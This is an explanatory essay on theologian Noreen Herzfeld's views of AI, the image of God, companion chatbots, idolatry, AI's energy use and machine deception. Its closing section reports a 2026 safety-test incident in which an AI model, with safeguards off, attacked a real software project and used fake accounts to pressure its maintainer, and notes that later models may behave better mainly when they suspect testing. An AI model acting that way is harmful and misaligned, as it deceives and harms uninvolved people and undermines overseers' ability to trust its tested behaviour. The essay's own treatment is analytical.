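# Noreen Herzfeld on artificial intelligence, the image of God and human relationship

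## Three readings of the image of God and three kinds of AI

Noreen Herzfeld is a computer scientist and theologian who writes about what artificial intelligence (AI) means for the Christian understanding of human beings. She studied mathematics and music at St. Olaf College, took master's degrees in mathematics and computer science at Penn State in 1982, and then taught computer science at the College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University, two partner schools in Minnesota. In 2000 she completed a doctorate in theology at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley and, according to ZRS Koper, a Slovenian research centre where she also works, returned to Minnesota as Reuter Professor of Science and Religion. When she gave the lecture recorded in Upper House's *AI x Faith* in March 2026, she headed a programme in Benedictine spirituality and ecotheology at Saint John's graduate school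 of theology and belonged to a Vatican research group on AI. Her publication list at the two Minnesota schools begins with a 1989 article on AI. Her main books are *In Our Image* (2002), *Technology and Religion* (2009) and *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023).

In the 1980s, while Herzfeld was teaching a course on AI, philosophers such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus were arguing over whether anyone could build a machine with a mind. She recalls in The UpWords Podcast's *What Does It Mean to Be Human in the Age of AI?* that she wondered instead why anyone would want to. Computers are most useful when they do what people do badly, such as searching an enormous database, yet science fiction writers and many computer scientists kept imagining machines that resembled people. She spent a sabbatical on the question but made no progress, because it concerned human motives, which her training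 had not covered. She found a way to approach it when she noticed that engineers were trying to make computers in their own image, as God makes human beings in his in Genesis 1:26–27.

Theologians call the teaching in those verses the image of God, or *imago Dei*. An image is always partial, so Herzfeld asked which part of themselves people try to copy in a machine, and whether it is the same part they believe they share with God. She answered in *In Our Image* and, more briefly, in an article of the same year, *Creating in Our Own Image* (2002). She sorted what theologians have said about the image into three groups, then looked for a counterpart to each in the history of AI.

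### Reason and symbolic AI

The oldest reading is the substantive interpretation, which holds that the image of God is a quality each person has, usually reason. Aristotle had defined the human being as the rational animal, and Christian writers up to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century mostly connected the image with the intellect. Augustine found it in a triad of reason, will and memory. Herzfeld's modern example is the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who treated reason as only part of the image. Which quality is chosen matters less to her argument than the fact that, on this view, it is within the individual, whether or not the individual ever uses it.

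Symbolic AI, the early approach to the field, made a similar assumption about intelligence. Its founders supposed that thought consists of ideas, that complex ideas break down into simple ones, and that a finite set of rules governs how they combine, much as geometry follows from a few axioms. If so, anything that can store symbols for the simple ideas and a program for the rules can think. The approach soon worked in closed domains such as chess, which has thirty-two pieces, sixty-four squares and a short list of legal moves. Programs for medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting had similarly narrow subjects.

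It then failed at things a two-year-old can do, such as recognising a face in different settings or following a simple story. Herzfeld attributes this to a lack of common sense, the millions of bits of knowledge that people use without noticing and that a program lacks as soon as it nears the edge of its subject. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to supply that knowledge by entering a vast number of elementary facts. He planned on ten years, but by 2002 the program had shown no sign of learning by itself. Other critics thought the difficulty went deeper than missing facts. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores pointed out that nobody calculates equations of balance and force while riding a bicycle. Herzfeld concludes that reason is hard to capture in symbols and hard even to understand apart from action.

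### Dominion and Deep Blue

Twentieth-century biblical scholars also moved towards interpreting the image of God in terms of action. In 1915 Johannes Hehn proposed that "image of God" in Genesis is a royal title, not a description of human nature. The Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad developed this into a functional interpretation, in which the image is a task. Ancient kings set up statues of themselves in provinces where they did not appear in person, as a sign of their claim to rule. Von Rad argued that God similarly places human beings on earth as his emblem and deputy. The Hebrew noun for "image" supports this reading, since elsewhere in the Old Testament it can mean a solid copy or an idol. So does a statue found in Syria in 1979, whose inscription refers to the ruler's likeness with Aramaic relatives of the two words that Genesis 1:26 uses for "image" and "likeness".

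Herzfeld's counterpart is the AI of the 1980s and after, whose builders stopped modelling thought and measured success by whether a program did a job that people used to do. Her main example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It examined 200 million moves a second and looked fourteen moves ahead, with no intuition and no ability to learn, so that its programmers had to adjust it for each opponent. (Chess is also her example of an early symbolic success, and Deep Blue followed explicit rules as well. What separates these two categories is the builders' aim more than their technique.)

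Herzfeld finds two faults in the functional approach to AI. First, almost every computer program does something a person once did, so a functional definition cannot separate AI from ordinary software. Second, a collection of separate programs, each with its own methods, is unlikely to produce the humanlike intelligence that many in the field still wanted.

### Relationship, the Turing test and Cog

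The relational interpretation, on which the image exists in relationships with God and with other people, owes most to the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. He worked from the same two verses as von Rad but focused on different phrases. He took the plural in "Let us make humankind in our image" to refer to God himself, not to a heavenly court. Because the Christian God is a Trinity, there is within God an "I" that can call and a "Thou" that can answer. Barth read "male and female he created them" to mean that human beings, too, are made to face one another. If God is in himself an I-Thou relationship, in which each side meets the other as a person, then people image God by standing in such relationships, first with God and second with each other.

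Barth was strict about one further point: the image is the relationship itself and not the capacity for it. A capacity would be one more quality that individuals own, like reason, and the view would slide back into the substantive interpretation. (Anne Foerst, a theologian who studied the robot Cog, sees in the image God's promise to relate to human beings.)

Barth deliberately began with God because he thought that people who study human nature by looking at themselves have no outside standpoint. The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg objected that Barth had actually started with a philosophy of human relations, close to that of the Jewish thinker Martin Buber, and projected it onto the Trinity. Herzfeld reports this objection in a note but does not answer it. The objection is serious because if the I-Thou pattern came from human life, finding it in God proves nothing about human life.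 Still, Pannenberg was attacking Barth's derivation more than his conclusion, since he too gave openness to others a central place in human nature, and Herzfeld lists him among the relational theologians.

The relational reading is easier to defend as Christian theology than as an account of what the Hebrew writer meant. Genesis 1 was written centuries before Christians had a doctrine of the Trinity, and Herzfeld acknowledges that the functional interpretation dominates biblical scholarship.

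For Herzfeld, the counterpart in AI is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator is wrong as often as right, the machine counts as intelligent. The machine's inner workings don't matter, and neither does its skill at any particular task. Answering every sum correctly would even reveal that it was a machine. It has to hold up its side of a conversation, so Herzfeld calls this a relational definition of intelligence.

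Turing also suggested that the way to build such a machine might be to construct something like a child's mind and educate it. Rodney Brooks and his laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried something similar with the robots Cog and Kismet. They gave the robots bodies and wanted them to learn a newborn's skills, such as grasping an object or recognising a face, through social contact with the researchers. In 2002 Cog could follow a moving object with its eyes and pull back an arm when someone touched it, and Herzfeld thought the project too new to judge. She also drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who argued that much of what makes people intelligent lies outside any single head, as in the shape of a hammer, which holds knowledge that perhaps nobody ever worked out explicitly.

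### Why she prefers the relational reading

Herzfeld told The UpWords Podcast that when she began her research, she would probably have placed the image in the intellect, rather than in relationship as Barth did. She changed her mind mainly because reason and function both come in degrees. If the image lay in either, infants, people with severe disabilities, people in a coma and people near death would have less of it than others, or none. She says that placing the image in relationship leaves nobody out. In the 2002 article, she mentions a 93-year-old friend who can do very little any more but is no less in God's image.

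Whether it does depends on which relationship is meant. Human relationships vary as much as reasoning does, and some people have hardly any. God's relationship to a person cannot vary with that person's abilities, and the argument rests on this part of Barth's view. For a reader who does not believe in God, the argument is weaker, because a person in a coma would keep their standing only as long as other people continued to relate to them.

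Herzfeld has other reasons for reading the image as relationship. A triune God is a relationship, so Christians have their own grounds for expecting the image to be one. Intellect is also social, because nobody thinks anything up entirely alone. And she believes that defining people by function feeds the fear of being replaced. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that robots might supplant the human species. Herzfeld writes that Joy may be right to be afraid if human life centres on doing tasks, because machines can and will do much of the work, but that people need not fear replacement if it centres on relationships. Her argument addresses the fear of losing one's worth, but not the risk that a machine will take someone's job or do physical harm.

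The later chapters of *In Our Image* build on the same preference. Herzfeld observes that films portray purely rational, controlling computers as threats, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, while audiences warm to companions like R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. *Our robots, ourselves* (Edwards, 2002) summarises her argument that each reading of the image carries its own temptation. Those who identify themselves with their reason dream of uploading their minds and living for ever. Those who prize dominion use AI to extend their control over nature. Those who look for relationship hope to build a companion to take the place of God and neighbour, which Herzfeld regards as idolatry.

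### How well the parallel holds

The philosopher Dennis Weiss (2002) made the sharpest early criticism of the scheme in a review also titled *In Our Image*. He argued that Herzfeld had to distort the field of AI somewhat to make it fit. The Turing test uses conversation to detect intelligence, but that does not mean intelligence consists in conversation. Symbolic AI researchers had long treated the Turing test as their own goal. Lenat wanted Cyc to take part in everyday talk, yet Herzfeld classifies Cyc under reason. Weiss also complained that she had left out neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, although by his account they already dominated the field.

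With hindsight, Herzfeld's most serious omission seems to be neural networks. They made it possible for software to recognise faces and follow simple stories, which it now does routinely. This bears out her doubts about symbolic AI, but the breakthrough came from a branch of research that her three pairings leave out.

Weiss also found it odd that Herzfeld uses the course of AI research to support the view that relationship is the centre of human nature, and then warns readers not to confuse humans with machines. If the failures of one programming method can count as evidence about human nature, the successes of another can count against her view. Her theological reasons do not have this weakness, since they do not depend on AI research.

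AI has since had a success on the Turing test itself. In 2002 Herzfeld wrote that "no computer has yet come close to passing this test". She had tried some of the programs entered for an annual Turing test competition and found that a metaphor or a sudden change of topic was enough to expose them. As an example of continuing optimism, she cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would master the test by 2030.

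Kurzweil's prediction came true years early. In a 2025 study, published the following year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's three-party version of the test. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Some of the programs were large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. In one condition the researchers told the model to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang, and in the other they told it only that it was taking part in a Turing test.

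| Program | Instructions | Share of games in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot of the 1960s | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no persona | 21% |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human nearly three times in four. Even without it, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met Turing's forecast that by 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. Judges still could not reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a human in longer conversations. In a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes of chat, they picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17% (Dolan, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 2026). A small Finnish trial,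 *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

Herzfeld offered an explanation for such a result three years before the Jones and Bergen study. In Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 67*, a 2022 interview, she cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who said that if a computer ever passed, it would be because people had become more like computers. He may be partly right, since typing to a stranger for a few minutes is a limited encounter, and the judges were looking for typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of humanity. But judges from the same pool usually recognized ELIZA as a machine under the same conditions, so the difference in results came from the machines rather than from a change in people.

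Bergen's own reading is more helpful to Herzfeld. He thinks the test now measures "humanlikeness" and not intelligence. Herzfeld had treated the test as a minimum requirement, since a machine would have to be able to converse to be a partner but would also have to meet further conditions.

By 2026 Herzfeld had revised the parallel. In her lecture for Upper House, she assigns reason to the 1960s, function to the 1980s, when expert systems each did one thing, and relationship to the 2000s, with chatbots, which she calls relational AI. The actual history is less orderly. Turing proposed his test before symbolic AI existed, and the chatbot ELIZA dates from the 1960s, the decade she assigns to reason. Today's systems also fit more than one category. In the same lecture, she describes asking the chatbot Claude to write a computer program, which is clearly a functional use.

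Replacing Cog and Kismet with chatbots as the example of relational AI also changes what "relational" means. In 2002 the word covered two of Turing's ideas, that intelligence shows itself in conversation and that a mind might acquire it by growing up among people. A large language model shows intelligence in conversation without having grown up among people, and without the body that Brooks thought essential. Herzfeld admits she had not expected a great mass of words and some statistics to reproduce so much of human thought and "human relationality". Yet the models needed the written record of millions of people before they could talk at all, and she says that nobody could have built them before the internet had gathered it. Haugeland's point about the hammer still holds up fairly well, since the models learned from knowledge that people had built up together.

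## Can an AI be a partner? Barth's four criteria

Herzfeld expects more of a partner than conversation. In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (Fortress Press, February 2023), she asks whether people can have authentic relationships with an AI and how the spread of AI changes the way people relate to one another. In a 2024 review for Reading Religion, Michael Toy notes that she wrote the book for pastors and that she answers no to the first question.

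Herzfeld takes her standard from Barth's *Church Dogmatics*, which names four marks of full human encounter. She gives each mark a chapter and connects it with something an AI might lack.

| Barth's criterion | What Herzfeld connects it with | Chapter title |
|---|---|---|
| Look the other in the eye | Embodiment | "Do We Need Bodies?" |
| Speak to and hear the other | Communication | "Do You Hear Me, Alexa?" |
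| Aid the other | Agency | "AI, Agency, and Autonomy" |
| Do it gladly | Emotion | "AI, Free Will, and Emotion" |

Each of these chapters ends with a case study of an AI application already in use, such as autonomous weapons or robots used for company or sex. Toy also mentions Herzfeld's account of facial recognition as a means of controlling populations, and her fondness for stories of failure, such as the program that could tell dogs from wolves only if there was snow in the picture.

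### What Barth asks for

The criteria are more demanding than they sound. In Herzfeld's 2002 account, looking someone in the eye means recognising them as separate from oneself and yet a fellow being, and hiding nothing in return. Speech need not use words, but each side must address the other personally and understand the other. Aid includes receiving help as well as giving it, and Barth wrote that he needed other people's assistance "as a fish needs water". "Gladly" means that nobody forces the help, and Barth thought no one could be "reluctantly human".

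At that time Herzfeld concluded that a machine would need self-consciousness and free will to meet this standard. She did not mention emotion, and she considered the body the less important part of looking someone in the eye. By her 2018 interview in Christianity Today, *Your Brain Is Not a Computer*, the body had become central to her view. She said that people need bodies to be in authentic relationship with one another, and that love needs emotions that the body feels.

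The book follows this later view, which is easier to apply because a chatbot obviously has no body, whereas self-consciousness is hard to check for in a machine. But the view also makes Herzfeld's case depend on a claim about how emotions work, for which she relies more on psychologists than on Barth.

### Rosanna Ramos and Eren

In a lecture at Upper House on 11 March 2026, Herzfeld applied the criteria to Rosanna Ramos and her companion chatbot. Ramos, who runs a jewellery business in the Bronx, created the chatbot on the app Replika in 2022. She held a virtual wedding with it in March 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Woman who ‘married’ an AI chatbot after toxic relationships*. The chatbot is named Eren Kartal (Euronews, 2023), though the lecture transcript has "Aaron". The marriage has no legal standing. The National's *AI do* (2023) reports that Ramos paid extra so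 that the app would call Eren her husband.

Herzfeld and *The Man of Your Dreams*, a feature in The Cut, both describe Eren as a Libra who is six foot three, has sky-blue eyes, bakes, and reads mysteries. Ramos also had a long-distance boyfriend, but she told the magazine that she had never been more in love with anyone than with Eren.

On the first criterion, Eren's avatar gives Ramos a pair of eyes to look into on a screen, but nobody is physically there. The two do talk, and conversation is the criterion a chatbot comes closest to meeting. Herzfeld objects that Ramos cannot know whom she is talking to, because the company records what she says. A human friend might repeat a secret, but the speaker at least knows who heard it. Herzfeld also describes a South Korean chatbot service for widows whose operators, she says, were waiting to collect credit card numbers.

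Eren can give aid too, but mostly in words. Herzfeld tells students who find a chatbot more satisfying than a boyfriend or girlfriend that it won't bring them chicken soup when they have the flu. This is not her best argument, since a friend who lives far away can't either. Barth's wording supports a stronger argument that she doesn't pursue in the lecture. He wanted each side to need the other's help, and Eren needs nothing. It asks Ramos for feedback, which she values, but it is no worse off if she never replies.

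### Why "gladly" decides the matter

Eren partly meets the first three criteria but does not meet the fourth, acting gladly, at all. Herzfeld says that to do something gladly, one must do it freely and feel glad.

She asks whether Eren could tell Ramos that it didn't want to talk tonight. It couldn't, because it has to respond as programmed. In her 2022 interview with Beatrice Institute, she called coerced help slavery and said that a sex robot that cannot refuse is a sex slave. Her worry is about the owner, who gets used to a partner whose consent never comes into question. "Slave" is still a strange word for the robot itself, which in her view has no feelings and no will to override.

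In February 2023 the company behind Replika began to censor sexual conversations, and bots that had acted as willing lovers stopped doing so. Some users grieved, and one said that if his bot had been real, the change would have been murder. Eren and the other bots could now, in a sense, refuse their users, but the company made that decision, just as it had made them willing before. The episode therefore supports Herzfeld's point about freedom.

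Her argument about emotion draws on the psychologist Jerome Kagan, who divided an emotion into four stages. The senses perceive something, the body changes, the brain analyses the perception and the bodily change together, and then it comes up with a response. Herzfeld's example is a hiker in the Minnesota backwoods who hears rustling and knows there are black bears about. The hiker's heart races before the brain has worked out what made the noise. An AI can perceive a stimulus, analyse it and choose a response, but it skips the second stage because it has no body to react. Herzfeld therefore thinks that it mimics emotions without having them.

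She compares this with people who lack the bodily feeling of empathy but are good at calculating what others expect. "We call those people sociopaths," she says, and she predicts that life with an AI will feel much the same, charming at first and empty in the long run. *AI fails to fill the role of 'man's best friend'* (Fritz, 2023) quotes her calling the lack of emotion AI's "biggest shortcoming".

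The comparison between a chatbot and a sociopath works for the missing empathy, but less well for the harm. A sociopath is dangerous because he has wants and will use other people to satisfy them. On Herzfeld's account a chatbot has no wants, although the company that sells it has its own interests. Kagan's stages also describe emotion in creatures like us. If he is right, today's chatbots have no emotions of the human kind, but that doesn't rule out a future machine having something that plays the same role as a hiker's racing heart.

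### Love made to measure

Herzfeld's second question, about what AI does to people, would matter even if everyone agreed that Eren is not a real partner. She borrows a phrase from Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who says people want robot companions to give them love that is "safe and made to measure". Herzfeld objects that this kind of love never requires the user to change. In an interview with The UpWords Podcast, she recalls a boyfriend who loved baseball, which she thought horrendously boring. She went to the games anyway and found them less boring once she knew something about the sport. She says the monks at Saint John's see community life in a similar way, as people who don't always get along bumping into each other every day until the rough spots wear off.

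She adds a commercial reason to expect the opposite from chatbots. Users who dislike what one chatbot says can switch to another, so competing companies make their products as agreeable as they can. She notes that Pope Leo calls the result love for sale. The user then gets a reflection of himself that constantly approves of him. Herzfeld calls this narcissism in Turkle's sense, which refers less to vanity than to a sense of self so weak that it needs constant support from outside.

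Ramos describes Eren in much the same terms, but means them as praise. She likes that it is "a blank slate" without other people's "baggage, attitude, ego". She says that she is in control, and that chatbots reflect their users' personas back to them. Another Replika user, Margaret Skorupski, used her chatbot as an outlet for her negative feelings, and its role-play grew so violent that she eventually "killed" it. That bot was not agreeable, so mirroring seems to describe the problem better than flattery does.

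Herzfeld's lecture leaves out that Ramos also told The Cut she had suffered sexual and physical abuse growing up, had been homeless, and had looked for help without success. She said that with Eren it was as if she was "finally getting my voice". A woman with that history has good reason to want safety first, though Turkle's phrase makes "safe" sound like a fault. Herzfeld's point about growth could still be true for her later.

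Herzfeld also worries about effects beyond couples. She told Beatrice Institute that AI narrows the neighbourhood, although some people think it gives us new neighbours to love. Her reasons are that social media algorithms show people what they already like, and that a robot that is always cheerful may be easier company than a person. She also doesn't think that people may treat machines however they please. She mentions hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across Canada and parts of Europe before somebody in Philadelphia tore it apart. The robot felt nothing, but she believes the act was bad for whoever did it. She cites Aristotle, who held that people become virtuous by repeating virtuous acts, and Saint Benedict, who told his monks to treat the monastery's ordinary goods like the vessels of the altar.

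### The calf, the tabernacle and Father Justin

Herzfeld also uses Turkle's phrase to define an idol as a god that is safe and made to measure. People who make their own god expect to control it. She admits that very few would call AI a god, and that a Church of AI in Silicon Valley attracted hardly anyone. But people accept AI's answers as if they came from on high. They also describe it in words that believers once reserved for God, as present everywhere, all-knowing and, according to its promoters, all-powerful.

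An object is not an idol just because humans made it. In the book of Exodus, the Israelites make a golden calf, but they also build the tabernacle, a tent that signifies God's presence among them. Herzfeld distinguishes the two by who sets the terms of that presence. With the calf, the people try to guarantee and regulate it, while the tabernacle stands for God's promise to stay with them on his own terms, and what is inside remains a mystery to them. She puts AI with the calf because it can draw only on human experience, which it returns in the guise of a god. The Hebrew prophets told Israel what it did not want to hear, which a chatbot that a company has designed to please is unlikely to do.

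Her main example, which she calls somewhat silly, is Father Justin, a chatbot created by the organisation Catholic Answers to answer questions about Catholicism. It wore a clerical collar, and people began confessing their sins to it. A chatbot cannot give absolution, because it is not ordained, and no seal of confession protects what people type. Father Justin was later renamed Justin, and Herzfeld says people liked it much less.

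This is an odd case of idolatry, since those who confessed presumably still believed in God and were only wrong about who could hear them. It fits better with a broader remark in the same discussion, where Herzfeld, a Quaker, says that Christians whose prayers consist entirely of requests are treating God as an idol, or as "a souped-up AI". On that view, idolatry comes from what people want and existed long before computers.

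Herzfeld explains why people want more than a tool with Augustine's words to God, "our hearts are restless until they rest in you". She thinks that as belief in God declines, people look for another mind that is not human. They try to talk to animals, listen for extraterrestrials, and now try to build a companion. She offers no evidence that lost faith leads people to companion chatbots. Ramos, for example, talks about her disappointment with other people, not about God. Augustine's explanation goes deeper than loneliness for readers who already agree with him, but others may find that loneliness is a sufficient explanation.

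### Why the book ends with the body

The last chapter of the book is about the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became a human being in Jesus. Herzfeld argues that God took on a body to have a full relationship with human beings, and that if even God did this, a relationship without a body must be incomplete. For her, the sacraments continue this physical contact through water, bread and wine.

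The incarnation also helps Herzfeld with a problem in her criteria. Nobody can look God in the eye, yet Barth puts the relationship with God first. She can reply that people did see God in Jesus. But Christians also believe that God loved Israel for centuries before Jesus was born, when God had no body and so no heartbeat that could speed up, and Herzfeld herself says that God speaks to her in the silence of Quaker worship. So she can't hold that every real relationship needs two bodies, or that all love needs Kagan's second stage. She has to limit her argument to creatures, who can love only through their bodies. The argument still counts against Eren if machines, too, could love only through bodies, but that is in dispute.

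Herzfeld extends the argument to life after death. She complains that many Christians talk as if the soul flies off to heaven and leaves the body behind, although on Sundays they profess the resurrection of the body in the Apostles' Creed. In the Gospels, the risen Jesus eats and drinks, and Thomas touches the wound in his side. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, and some hope that people could live on by uploading their minds to computers. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 15. Lutheran?* (2023), Herzfeld contrasts this hope with bodily resurrection. Those who hope for this assume that a person is a pattern of information, which she sees as a return to the old split between mind and body.

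She also has practical objections to uploading. The brain has billions of neurons, each of which may connect to thousands of others, and the connections keep changing. The gut contains more neurons. She asks whether a person should upload at twenty, with the best mathematical ability, or at eighty, with the most memories. If someone uploaded every five years, which copy would be the real one? She says a body makes each of us unique because it exists in one place at one time.

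The brain's complexity may only mean that uploading would take a long time to achieve. The problem of copies is more serious, and not only for Christians. If two computers hold different versions of me, they can't both be me. Her question about the right age is a weaker objection, since it applies to a resurrected body too, though believers can at least leave the answer in that case to God.

Herzfeld objects on religious grounds that uploading a mind would preserve one part of a person to cheat death, whereas Jesus died and God then created something new. She also finds the wish to upload one's mind narcissistic. She asks what is so great about her mind that a machine should preserve it, using resources that later generations could put to better use.

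### From a noble quest to a limited tool

Herzfeld was once more sympathetic to people who wanted to build an AI partner. In 2002 she wrote that the search for an other to relate to "strikes me as far more noble" than merely wanting machines to do our work. By 2026 she had come to prefer machines that do our work, and she lists being a partner among the things that AI is good at but should not do. Her model of good AI is now AlphaFold, which only works out how proteins fold. She also approves of the Mars rover and of software that helps a surgeon locate a tumour. She wants people to ask whether they are using an AI to help their neighbour or substituting it for their neighbour or for God.

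The two judgements do not flatly contradict each other, because the partner she had in mind in 2002 was hypothetical and would have had self-consciousness and free will, while the companions that companies were selling by 2026 had, as far as she could see, neither. Still, in 2002 she offered Barth's criteria as "food for thought" for people trying to build a humanlike AI, and now she uses them to argue that nobody should try to build one.

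Her warning about idolatry has not changed. In the same 2002 article in which she praised the search, she wrote that it is idolatry to substitute relationships with our artifacts for relationships with God and other people. She also wrote that AI would disappoint anyone who looked to it for an I-Thou relationship, whether or not engineers ever succeeded in building AI.

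## Which dangers of AI she takes seriously

Herzfeld's case against AI companions does not depend on machines hurting anyone. But she has also written about larger dangers, beginning with a reply to two famous warnings. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, because it could redesign itself faster and faster while people are limited by slow biological evolution. In 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called AI an existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and wanted governments to regulate it before it was too late.

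### The human race and human civilisation

Herzfeld answered Musk and Hawking in a blog essay, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). She wrote that AI as versatile as the human brain was unlikely for "many, many years, if ever", since the brain is vastly more complex than present technology. She quoted Rodney Brooks, who made the robot Cog, as saying that the two men don't work in AI and so don't know how hard it is to turn any of it into a working product. She also quoted Jaron Lanier's joke that a Windows crash would save our species just as the robots were about to consume it.

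These are reasons to expect that such a machine will take a long time to build, but they don't address Hawking's subject, which was what would happen if somebody did build one.

Herzfeld worried more about "weak" AI, programs that do one thing very well, such as Deep Blue. She cited an estimate that automation had taken hundreds of thousands of American jobs since the 1990s, and a 2013 Oxford report's estimate that 47 percent of American jobs, many of them white-collar, were at risk in the coming decades. She saw the first political effects in the election of Donald Trump and the Brexit vote, and she blamed bots for spreading false news. People in one experiment did no better than chance at telling doctored photographs from real ones, and she expected AI to make sound and video just as easy to forge. Her last example was sex robots, which half the men in a 2016 German survey could imagine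 buying within five years. She thought this threat might truly be "existential".

Her evidence is uneven. Much of the job loss came from ordinary industrial automation, and being able to imagine a purchase is weak evidence that anyone will make it. Her warning about forgery has held up best. She ended by noting that Hawking spoke of the human race and Musk of human civilisation, and suggested that Musk's term was perhaps the right one. That stretches "existential" a good deal, since a civilisation can recover from an economic upheaval.

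### The race for AGI and its cost

Herzfeld's conclusion had changed far less than the technology by March 2026. In her lecture for Upper House, she said that large language models are not robust enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a human being across all fields. She also did not think they could lead to anything more intelligent than people. She attributed the race for AGI to "greed, plain and simple". In her view, each company knows that success is a long shot but hopes to make a fortune by getting there first, and trillions of dollars that could improve human lives go into what she called a black hole. In a podcast interview with Hebraic Thought, she argued that language models were already levelling off.

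She thinks people can ruin themselves just by pursuing AGI, because of the energy and water that data centres consume. In CASE's *Call Me Bigfoot*, an excerpt from a 2025 book chapter, she calls this the biggest problem with AI. She argues that all intelligence uses energy, that machine intelligence uses vastly more than human intelligence, and that the planet can sustain a few enthusiasts using AI but not everyone using it for everything. She describes a Microsoft data centre among the potato fields of Quincy, Washington, which uses 30 percent more energy than all the people in its county and employs about 75 of them. She told The UpWords Podcast that an AI answer takes ten times the energy of an ordinary Google search, because the program composes it from scratch each time.

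Herzfeld borrows the phrase "cold evil" from the writer Andrew Kimbrell for damage that people do without meaning any harm, through distance and lack of interest. She connects it with the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller can share the blame for a wounded man's plight without having beaten him.

Many of her energy figures cover data centres as a whole, which handle email and films as well as AI. In the chapter she says that data centres, if they were a country, would rank between Japan and India in energy use, but in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* she predicts the same rank for AI alone. She also cites a University of Massachusetts estimate that training a "typical" language program emits 284 tons of carbon dioxide. That estimate is a poor guide to ordinary training because it came from a search through many possible designs, which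 used an unusually large amount of computing.

Even if the figures were perfect, showing that AI adds to climate change would not show that it dooms humanity. AI is one of many sources of emissions, and how much it emits depends on what the power stations burn. Herzfeld's complaint that technology companies have abandoned their 2030 climate pledges to win the AI race is better supported.

People in the industry often reply that AI will help solve climate change. Herzfeld answers that we already know the solutions but lack the political will, and that AI can map every tree in a forest but can't stop us from cutting one down. Her point about politics is fair, but she underrates technology, since cheaper batteries, for example, reduce the political will a country needs.

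Her practical advice varies. On the podcast she told beginners not to use AI at all, mainly for ecological reasons. At Upper House she called a colleague's total refusal to use AI a principled stand, but said AI had become almost unavoidable and people should limit their use of it.

### Can a machine lie?

Like climate damage, the danger described in *The Sorcery of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Herzfeld, 2018) requires no intention on the machine's part. Herzfeld compares AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders it to fetch water and falls asleep, and it floods the workshop because nobody told it how big the tank was or that a flood would be bad. She is responding to Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and shares his fear that AI will miss the context of its instructions and reach conclusions nobody can explain. She retells an old story,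 possibly untrue, about a military program that seemed to find hidden tanks in photographs but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

She disagreed with Kissinger's claim that AI sets its own objectives. She wrote that volition depends on knowing what one is doing and wanting to do it, and that AI can do neither.

Herzfeld's comparison of AI to the sorcerer's apprentice's broom is closer to Hawking's view than her 2017 essay was. Many researchers who fear advanced AI worry that a very capable system will pursue a badly stated goal after people have lost the power to stop it, even if it hates no one. Herzfeld differs from them mainly in how powerful she expects AI to become.

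In 2023 she applied her view of volition to deception, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Herzfeld argued that an AI can produce only bullshit, because it has no intention or motive to lie and, without a body, emotions or an awareness of other minds, has no internal basis for judging whether a statement is true. She wrote that when a computer deceives us, we should look for the hidden person who benefits. This is good advice in a case like the South Korean chatbot for widows, where swindlers were behind the program.

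A test in July 2026 is harder for her to explain. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

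"Bullshit" seems the wrong word here, because the model was closer to Frankfurt's liar. A fake account works only if someone believes a real person is behind it, so the model was producing falsehoods suited to another person's beliefs. Asking who benefited doesn't help either, because there was no swindler, and neither the institute nor Anthropic had anything to gain from an attack on a stranger's project.

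Herzfeld could still say that the model wanted nothing, since Anthropic's phrase describes what the model did and doesn't establish whether it had intentions in her sense. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. This fits her suspicion that its words are not connected to much else. But knowing that the fake accounts had no wishes behind them would not have helped the maintainer, so her point offers little protection. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

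The broom comparison explains the episode better than the 2023 argument does, and it keeps attention on the people who ran the test with the safeguards off.

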